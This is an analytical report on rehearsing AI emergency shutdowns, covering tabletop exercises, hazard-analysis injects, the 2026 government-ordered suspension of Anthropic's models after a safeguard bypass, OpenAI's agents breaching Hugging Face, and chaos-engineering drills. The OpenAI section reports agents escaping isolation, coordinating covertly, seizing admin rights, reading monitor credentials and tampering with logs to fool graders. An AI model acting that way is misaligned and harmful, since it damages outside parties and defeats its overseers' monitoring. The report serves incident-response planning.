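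The findings also reflect the judgment of RAND's own analysts. Notetakers recorded what participants asked for and what their discussion seemed to imply they needed. Analysts who had watched the exercises then reviewed the notes and picked out the main issues. Another team might have picked different issues from the same conversations. Smith and colleagues call the report an initial view and plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs.

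All participants in RAND's exercise represented the American side. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington that April in which some participants played foreign actors, including China, and others played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence. Having someone play China lets a group find out that a rival has misunderstood its intentions, though a symposium guest in Washington is still guessing how Beijing would act.

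One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. CISA had published its playbook three months earlier, but that was a guide to sharing cybersecurity information and would hardly have been enough for this scenario, so Huang may have been right in substance. Still, his remark shows why someone should check whether the gaps identified in a tabletop are real. Participants know only part of what their government has, and the missing list of pumping stations may be held by an office that was not invited.

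Even so, RAND's exercises are fairly good evidence that something is missing. If experienced officials can't say how they would switch off a fleet of compromised delivery robots, either no method exists or the people who would order the shutdown don't know about it. Either problem is worth fixing before an emergency.

A successful shutdown in the exercise would not have been evidence that a real one would work. If a fifth group had confidently ordered the robots off, and the facilitator had announced an hour later in the scenario that they had stopped, that result would have been scripted. Nobody would have contacted a manufacturer in Shenzhen on a Sunday, sent a command to a machine whose software an attacker had altered, or discovered that the same command also stops hospital delivery carts.

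### Deriving injects from a hazard analysis

RAND's researchers chose their scenario by judging which risks matter most. This is reasonable, but it favours dramatic events. A company testing its own plan also needs to find ordinary failures, such as an order that comes two hours late. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) shows how to look for them methodically. Engineers use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. Its premise is that accidents often happen when every component works as designed but the people and machines in charge give the wrong commands, or give them at the wrong time.

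The analysis has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands that each person, team or program can give and the information that comes back. In the third stage, they take each command and ask how it could cause harm. There are four possibilities:

- nobody gives the command when it is needed
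- someone gives it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stays in force for too long or too short a time

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. Mylius calls the results "loss scenarios" and suggests that AI companies share them with governments for tabletop exercises.

Mylius' example is an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to the company's secret code. The loss to prevent is the theft of that code, and the hazard is that the agent sends it to someone outside. The company's defence team can shut the agent down. The four possibilities for the shutdown command are that the team doesn't shut the agent down during a theft, shuts it down when there is no theft, shuts it down too late, or keeps it offline for longer than necessary.

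Mylius traces the late shutdown and the theft of the code to a conflict inside the company. Every machine works properly and the team detects the attempted theft, but the company badly wants to finish an important piece of research. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, managers underestimate the damage a theft would do, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when the research leaders object.

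A planner can turn this into an inject. For example, at 4:10 p.m. on a Thursday, the monitoring team sees a research agent try to copy part of the company's code to an outside server. The head of research phones the security lead, says the agent will finish its work on Saturday, and asks to keep it running under closer watch until then. The facilitator asks the security lead what happens next, then asks everyone else who could overrule that decision.

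The observers can now note whether anyone orders a shutdown, how long the argument lasts, and whether the written plan settles it or both sides can quote the plan in their favour. If the group chooses closer monitoring, the facilitator can report at half past six that the agent has tried again through an unmonitored channel. If the group orders a shutdown, the next question could be whether the head of research's staff can switch the agent back on.

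The main advantage over inventing scenarios is coverage. A plan with ten commands gives planners forty possibilities to consider, and they can easily see which ones no exercise has included. The work need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA to the reliability of a service, working part-time over five months. Google estimated that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

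The method can still miss whatever the analysts leave out of the diagram. Mylius drew the boundary around a single company, so customers and regulators don't appear, though he suggests a broader analysis could include regulators and the firms that supply computing power. Companies may be reluctant to take part in one, because a list of ways a shutdown might fail is useful to a government planning an exercise but could also help an attacker or someone suing the company.

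Even a well-chosen inject has the same limit as any other tabletop question, because people answer it without facing the consequences. The security lead can easily defy the head of research in an exercise, but might hesitate in a real incident, when doing so might mean throwing away weeks of expensive work over what could be a false alarm.

### Do tabletops improve later performance?

Finding gaps is useful only if people respond better afterwards, and a tabletop exercise alone doesn't show that they will. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on federal cybersecurity, argues that a completed assessment can't show whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. It recommends that agencies and infrastructure operators judge their exercises by shared criteria. Shared criteria would at least make results comparable,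 so a company could tell whether it was improving from year to year.

Real incidents are a poor way to measure the benefit of tabletop exercises. OpenAI took part in CISA's four-hour exercise in Virginia in June 2024 and had to deal with the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. In between, its models, staff and procedures had all changed, and the 2024 scenario was a different kind of event, so it would be hard to tell how much the exercise affected OpenAI's handling of the incident. Comparing companies that hold exercises with companies that don't has another problem, because those that do are probably more careful in other ways too.

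The further runs RAND plans could test the advice that came out of the exercises, but not whether taking part makes anyone better at handling an emergency. Smith and colleagues may give future participants a way to trace the attack quickly, or finished playbooks to criticise. If groups that can trace the attack still argue about how to respond, faster attribution is less useful than the first four groups believed.

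A large AI company could test that directly. It could give a tabletop exercise on the late-shutdown scenario to half of its monitoring team's shifts, chosen at random. A month later it could run an unannounced functional exercise on every shift, with a fake alert, real phone calls and a simulated shutdown, and time how long each shift takes to order the shutdown after the alert. The result would be rough with only a handful of shifts, but it would measure how people actually responded.

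## A real shutdown: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable AI models for all customers worldwide because of an order from the US government. This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The shutdown involved most of the steps that a full-scale exercise would cover, though nobody intended it as a test.

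The two models share one underlying system. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, three days before the order.

### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

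The administration feared that hostile users could access the model's hacking abilities. Officials described the order as a last resort after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix it or pause access.

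Anthropic called the action disproportionate in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It argued that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass. It thought that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

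Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. This supports its view that the finding was minor, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The tests don't fully answer the officials, who regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any rival model. A gap in such a model's safeguards may be a concern even if the first thing anyone gets through it is harmless.

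### The evening of 12 June

Officials phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) puts the call at 1:15. Anthropic asked what exactly the threat was, and the deadline passed with both models still running.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national without a licence, on threat of criminal and civil penalties. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that this meant taking the models offline and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

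Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, told customers at 9:26 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly four hours and forty minutes after the order and nine hours after the first phone call.

Anthropic's engineers may have needed much less than four hours and forty minutes to withdraw the models, because its executives spent part of the evening trying to change officials' minds. In a drill, an observer could separately log when the order arrived, when someone decided to comply, and when the last request failed. But the public record of this shutdown consists mostly of status notices and anonymous accounts from people with a side to defend.

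In its statement, Anthropic clearly identified the two models customers had lost, told them that all others still worked, and apologised. The status notice was less helpful because it contained only a link to the statement. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) lists the notice's severity as "minor", which presumably suits a brief fault better than a deliberate withdrawal with no end date.

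Many people use Claude through other companies, which had to pass on the news. GitHub (2026) told users of its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day which Claude models they could still choose. Netlify, a web hosting company, posted its notice at 4:25 the next morning, more than six hours after users lost access. It marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although Fable remained unavailable until July. A customer relying on that page could easily have thought the model was back.

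### Why a narrow order cut off everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French citizen in Boston, whom export rules treat much like a customer in France. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

It was also unclear who counted as foreign. The Inquirer's report included green card holders, who are permanent residents of the United States, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition in the export rules leaves out lawful residents. The essay also casts doubt on whether letting someone send prompts to a model is an export. Engineers can hardly write a filter in an evening when its requirements are open to legal dispute.

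Even a filter that is 99 per cent accurate would make a million mistakes for every 100 million users, and each foreigner it let through could have been a violation. Given those penalties, turning everything off was the safe choice for the company. It may also have been the only choice the government would accept, if Lutnick's reply to Amodei is reported correctly.

Two weeks later, the government and Anthropic found a narrower way to restrict access. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic now only had to identify which organisation an account belonged to, which is far easier than establishing each user's citizenship. The engineers could have built a list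 of organisations earlier, but it would not have satisfied the original order.

### How a drill could test a narrower switch

A company could rehearse this without cutting off any customers. It would create test accounts on every route to the model, including its own app, the cloud platforms and resellers such as GitHub, and mark some of the accounts as barred. An exercise leader would then issue a mock order late on a Friday. Observers would time the process and count how many barred accounts still got answers and how many permitted ones lost access.

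Lawyers should take part, because the wording of the order determines what the engineers have to build. Before the drill, the company could ask the Commerce Department what evidence about a customer it would accept. If the department requires proof of citizenship from every user, the drill will probably show that a narrow cut-off is unworkable, which is useful to learn before an emergency. Lists of approved organisations would not cover ordinary consumers, and collecting passports from hundreds of millions of them would be expensive and intrusive.

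Anthropic could also have narrowed access by subject. Fable already sent some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company could keep a much stricter setting in reserve that sends anything resembling cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, for users of every nationality. A partial drill on one per cent of users would measure how much ordinary programming the setting blocks, and would stop if too many harmless requests failed. Officials might still have rejected this on 12 June, but Anthropic would have had another option to offer within 90 minutes besides leaving the model on or turning it off.

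### Customers and the fallback model

The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This is a plaintiff's claim about losing access to a product that had been on sale for three days. But Legion's case shows a difficulty in designing a narrower shutdown, because a filter that checked only the customer's home country would have let Legion's Canadian staff keep their access.

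Public bodies lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when they were suspended. The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos and lost it within days of receiving an offer.

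Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which mostly kept working. Opus 4.8 began producing more errors than usual at 10:03 p.m. on 12 June, within minutes of the cut-off, but recovered in about 15 minutes. IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June about a tenth of requests to the Sonnet and Opus models failed for just over half an hour, and that errors on Opus 4.8 lasted almost two hours.

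Displaced Fable users may have made Opus 4.8 less reliable after the suspension. A log kept by IsDown (2026) lists six incidents naming Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the suspension and five in the four days after it. The rate went up, but the numbers are small, incidents vary in length, and Opus 4.8 was already unreliable. Anthropic would have to compare traffic on Opus 4.8 before and after the suspension to settle the question.

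Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about the effects of suspending older models. Few businesses are likely to have rebuilt their operations around Fable in three days, and those that had tried it still had the tools they had used the week before. If they had relied on one model for a year, some of their software might not have worked with the fallback at all.

### Nineteen days to restore access

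Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. They then met with the Commerce Department, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. By Thursday, according to press reports, they were working on a deal to restore access and set out how to judge future failures of the safeguards.

Anthropic maintained that it had already dealt with the problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more, according to a US official quoted by Axios. Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers on AWS,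 Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform waited longer.

The main technical condition was a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the method Amazon found in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) warned businesses to expect more requests to end up with Opus 4.8. Customers who had built software on the original Fable therefore needed to retest that software, as they would after any upgrade.

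Anthropic took about a day to turn the models back on once it had permission, but getting permission took more than two weeks, partly because no one had settled beforehand what would count as a fix or who had to approve it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the original order and did not need to. Yet several agency heads approved the changes before the models were turned back on. An emergency plan should name the people who can end a shutdown as well as those who can order one, and a tabletop exercise would be a cheap way to find out whether they agree on the conditions.

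### Which steps the shutdown tested

The suspension tested three of the six steps in an emergency plan under real conditions, namely action, notification and restoration. Anthropic received an order late on a Friday and that evening cut off its own customers and got other companies to do the same. The commands worked, but the evidence comes from one company, a new model and a single night.

The suspension was a poorer test of the decision to shut down, because the government made that decision after Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic thought the danger was minor, so its refusal doesn't show what it would do if its own staff were frightened of a model, or how quickly they would act without a government deadline.

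Detection and assessment were also unusual. Researchers at another company raised the alarm about what people might do with the model, so no monitoring team had to notice the model acting against its operators' intent. The dispute showed that Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging how serious a failure of the safeguards was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such failures by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they unlock it for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find the method. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

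Fable and Mythos did not resist being withdrawn, so the suspension doesn't show how to handle a loss of control in which a model works against its operators. The order also let Anthropic keep the weights and didn't stop its American staff from using the models, so it didn't test whether a company can stop a model it is running internally, a problem OpenAI faced the following month.

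## A late response: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn two products because the government told it to, but OpenAI had to find out for itself that models inside the company were doing harm. It found out only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into a warning and let the test continue.

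### Eight weeks from first sign to disclosure

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal service meant for distributing software. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI's report covers this decision in one sentence, but Axios put the missed warnings in the headline of its article, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

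Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage in the software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

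Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco). Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. But on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, considers the best detail of the story. Hugging Face also said that the name of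 an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation, and this exchange is how OpenAI identified the attacker.

The incident became public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach, which is correct counting from the end of the break-in. Counting from the first day of the break-in, it took nine days.

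Stopping the models took time too. Responders began shutting down the active test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they shut down one more version, which had low traffic and which the earlier sweep had missed. A plan for stopping a model inside a company needs a reliable list of where the model is running.

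### What on-call staff knew on 27 June

According to OpenAI, the responders knew that something in the research environment was scanning other machines for openings, and that it came from a hacking test. They also knew that agents were using the software service to pass messages and move through the network.

The scanning was easy to explain, since models in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The messages should have been harder to explain, because the agents had set up their own way to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says that agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing.

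Other facts would have made the alert look more serious. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the software service the day before, but OpenAI doesn't mention responders finding evidence of this until 5 July. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in May could have told the responders about it, though OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did.

It's also unclear who could have ordered a stop. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against one, but doesn't say who received the advice or who could have overruled it. In OpenAI's governance framework from before the incident, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how to judge severity and whom to notify, and response teams contain incidents "if necessary". A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. Agents that secretly coordinate to get round network controls could fall under both plans, so each team could easily assume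 that the other was handling the problem. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing tests and approving their restart. That suggests the rights weren't clear in June, although OpenAI might have made the same promise if the rule was clear and nobody followed it.

OpenAI has published no threshold that would have required a stop. Its framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and nothing on 27 June came close. The reporting thresholds in state law wouldn't have helped, since they cover when a company must inform officials, not when it must halt a test. OpenAI's internal plan may have contained a stricter rule. If it didn't, a few people had to decide on a Saturday whether an odd result from a hacking test justified interrupting the test.

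### How much of this is hindsight?

The June alert looks like an obvious warning now that we know what happened on 11 July, but the on-call staff saw it among whatever else was going on that week. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its hacking tests produced. If there were ten a week and nearly all were harmless, stopping for each one would have made the tests almost impossible to finish. The decision to continue looks much worse if this was the only alert that month.

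Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted, but the agents found another way out. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the agents' message board, so they treated the problem as a compromised piece of software. An earlier pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate why agents in separate tests were talking to each other.

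### An exercise to test the decision

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) advises companies to define in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident and what staff should then do. It suggests thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls. A company could try out a simple version in which on-call staff pause a test if an agent works outside its assigned systems or communicates with another run, unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the test's written design allows it.

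The functional exercise below uses a simulated pause and would take an hour. It should take place at a weekend, without warning to the on-call team, because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday.

| Start | Inject | Expected action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The monitoring tool reports a program scanning machines in the research environment. Logs link it to a hacking test. | Open an incident, find the test's written design and phone its owner. | 10 minutes |
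| 10 minutes | Logs show agents in separate runs exchanging messages and moving through the network. The owner says that hacking is the point of the test and asks to let it finish. | Pause every run of the test and tell the heads of security and safety. | 20 minutes |
| 35 minutes | An engineer has closed the route the agents used and wants to restart. A colleague forwards a note from last month about agents reaching the internet. | Refuse the restart, check other tests for the same behaviour and look for traffic to outside companies. | 25 minutes |

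Observers should write down who gave the order to pause and how long it took. If the players let the test continue, the facilitator shouldn't correct them. The note from last month will then show whether more evidence changes their minds or they have become attached to their first explanation. The exercise includes a request to restart because OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July with the flaw fixed but the agents' behaviour unexplained.

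An exercise in which stopping is always right would teach staff to stop at everything. Planners can avoid this by hiding the alert among a dozen routine ones, and by sometimes using a harmless version in which the written design allows both the scanning and the messages, so staff should let the test run. A company may accept some needless pauses, but it should know how many its rule is likely to cause.

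A partial drill could test the pause itself. A company would have a big advantage over Anthropic in June, because an internal test has no customers. Staff could pick a running test at random, stop it and time how long that takes. They could also try to shut down every copy of one research model, then have another team search for any still running. Such a search might have found the version OpenAI discovered on 29 July. The drill would use some research time and computing, and the abort condition could be any sign that it was disturbing unrelated work.

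### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is a time limit. In an August post on the pace of its model development, OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

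Under the new rule, someone has to justify carrying on, whereas on 27 June someone apparently had to justify stopping. The two limits add up to an hour, compared with the five and a half hours it took on 19 July. Agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to controlling several groups of its servers, so an hour could have been fast enough.

Under this rule, staff under pressure to finish a test could still call an alert like June's a false positive and leave the test running. The scanning in June was real and the responders had correctly found its source, so the alert was not a false positive in the ordinary sense, but they also had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both seem to fit what responders saw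 in June, so the list could prevent this if staff have to escalate even when they think they understand the cause.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at catching this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches a known case could still miss a different one. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the models it watches.

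OpenAI is automating part of its incident response. It is building tools to halt all tests involving a given type of agent or task across the company, and wants tests to end automatically if the people it pages don't answer. Its long-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the technical report, OpenAI also promises continuous automated attacks on its own defences. The report does not mention rehearsing the human part of the response, such as the phone call at five on a Sunday morning, though OpenAI has said elsewhere that it holds preparedness exercises.

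Right after the incident, OpenAI also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so the pauses don't show how much work it would stop because of an incident alone. By 18 November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

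### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Jake Williams, a security expert who advises through IANS, called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence" because its security team knew that agents were exploiting the software service. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought the report made OpenAI look worse. She also complained that it gave other companies no practical advice, and said OpenAI could have set up and funded a working group on better procedures.

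OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary published the same day uses the stronger wording "should have". OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July weren't aware of the message board or its significance. That helps explain the leaders' decisions, but not why the people who did know hadn't told them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

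Williams' charge fits the restart on 7 July better than the decision of 27 June. In June the responders had seen a strange pattern with a plausible cause. By 7 July OpenAI had found unauthorised administrator control over part of its own infrastructure. It still resumed the hacking tests that day, two days after opening the incident, and did so without the monitoring of written reasoning that it already used elsewhere.

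Outsiders have had little chance to examine either decision. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to study the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covers what the agents did rather than how staff responded. Before publishing it, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For emergency planners, the most useful investigation would cover events from May onward and include interviews with the on-call staff about what they saw and why it seemed acceptable.

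People also disagree about what kind of failure this was. Ciaran Martin, speaking on a panel described in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, argued that the model "did what it was told" and that the failure lay in testing and containment. He warned against basing policy on circumstances that should rarely recur. OpenAI also saw the incident mainly as a security issue at first, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A good threshold would depend on what an agent is doing, so that on-call staff can stop it before anyone has settled why it is doing it.

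### Rehearsing for a quieter attack

The models were fairly easy to notice because they scanned networks, repeated the same actions and overloaded a service until it failed. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, advises companies to rehearse for an incident in which an adversary has told the model to avoid detection. Rob T. Lee, its chief AI officer, suggests tabletop exercises that use AI models without their usual safeguards, so that staff can see how fast an AI intrusion moves.

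That needs care, because the OpenAI incident began with models running under reduced safeguards in an environment OpenAI thought was isolated. Replaying a recorded attack would be safer. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, and responders could practise on the logs at their original speed. To make the attack harder to detect, planners could delete the obvious signs and leave one small clue, such as a single use of a decoy password that no legitimate program would try.

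Some evidence suggests that models could hide more than these agents did. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions to fool the software that scored the test. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors rely on, and saw little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. An exercise could assume that such tampering had succeeded, and give responders a clean log from the agents and a network record that contradicts it.

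Responders may also lose their own AI tools. When Hugging Face's team submitted data from the attack to leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team used a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers instead. An AI company could also lose its tools if it has to shut down the model its security staff use to read the logs. The facilitator can test for this by taking the AI assistant away halfway through the exercise.

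## Partial drills on live computer systems at Google, Netflix and Facebook

Large internet companies have been deliberately breaking their own services for about twenty years, often while customers are using them. Most of these tests are partial drills, in which staff switch something off but limit how much. The engineers who run them have published unusually frank accounts of what went wrong, and an AI company that wants to rehearse a shutdown can learn a good deal from them. However, these drills provide no practice in shutting down a system that resists, because ordinary servers can't resist being turned off.

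### Netflix: from one server to a whole region

Netflix rents its servers from Amazon, and any of them can fail without warning. Its engineers therefore wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that terminates servers at random, so that colleagues would design services that survive the loss. According to *The Antifragile Organization*, an account from inside the company, the program checks once an hour which services are running and terminates randomly chosen servers, even though they are serving customers. A team can change the odds that its own servers are chosen, or opt out.

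Netflix gradually introduces programs that cause failures. Engineers run a new one on a test copy of the system until it causes no trouble for users. They then run it for a few months on live services whose owners have volunteered, and later on every service whose owners haven't refused. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Chaos Monkey runs only in office hours, when engineers are around to fix what breaks. Programs like these also have to stop during a real incident, since they would weaken a system already in trouble.

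Losing a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world, is a much bigger problem than losing one server. In late 2012 a fault at Amazon cut off Netflix's service in the eastern United States for seven hours. Netflix then built a way to move all of a region's users elsewhere, and by 2017 it was practising this once a month. *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (Ramanujam, 2018) describes the steps. Engineers watch a single number, the count of customers who start a video each second. If it drops in one region, they add servers in the healthy regions and gradually redirect all of the failing region's traffic to them. Finally, they change the internet's address records so that customers' devices connect directly to the healthy regions.

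Evacuating a region used to take Netflix about 45 minutes, including 35 minutes waiting for extra servers to start. Netflix now keeps servers on standby, and the evacuation takes seven minutes. It has enough spare capacity to evacuate only one region at a time, so the procedure doesn't help if two regions fail together.

The region drill is also gentler than the disaster it prepares for. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so it acts as if the region had failed. Josh Evans, then its director of operations engineering, acknowledged in his slides that this was "not a true regional outage simulation", because staff moved the traffic in stages. Netflix had tried a harsher drill, a sudden failure, on a zone, which is a smaller unit within a region. According to Evans in *Embracing Failure*, that drill showed that some programs weren't set up to call other zones, and that mismatched time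 limits stopped the backups from taking over. Netflix went back to evacuating zones carefully and planned to return to sudden failures later.

Practice has also changed who needs to be involved. In *Availability, Latency, and Cost*, Blohowiak (2018) recalls that moving a region's traffic once involved vice-presidents, but by 2018 it usually ended with a short email saying that all was well. In *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts*, Lynch (2025) reports that by 2025 Netflix was shifting traffic between regions to cope with surges in demand. Using an emergency procedure for ordinary business may be the best way to keep it working, because staff soon notice if it breaks.

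### Netflix's experiments on one per cent of users

For smaller faults, Netflix built a system that runs experiments much like clinical trials. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. The system picks 1 per cent of users at random and makes that service fail for them. It picks another 1 per cent as a control group and leaves the service running for them. If the engineers are right that the service isn't essential, both groups should start videos at the same rate.

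The experiments run on weekdays between nine and five, and together they are limited to 5 per cent of traffic in any region. They stop automatically if too many customers are having trouble. This automatic stop was difficult to get right. A single faulty device that keeps retrying can produce many errors, so the engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid false alarms. The stop can also miss failures that affect only a small group of customers. If every owner of a rare brand of television loses service, the overall figures may hardly change.

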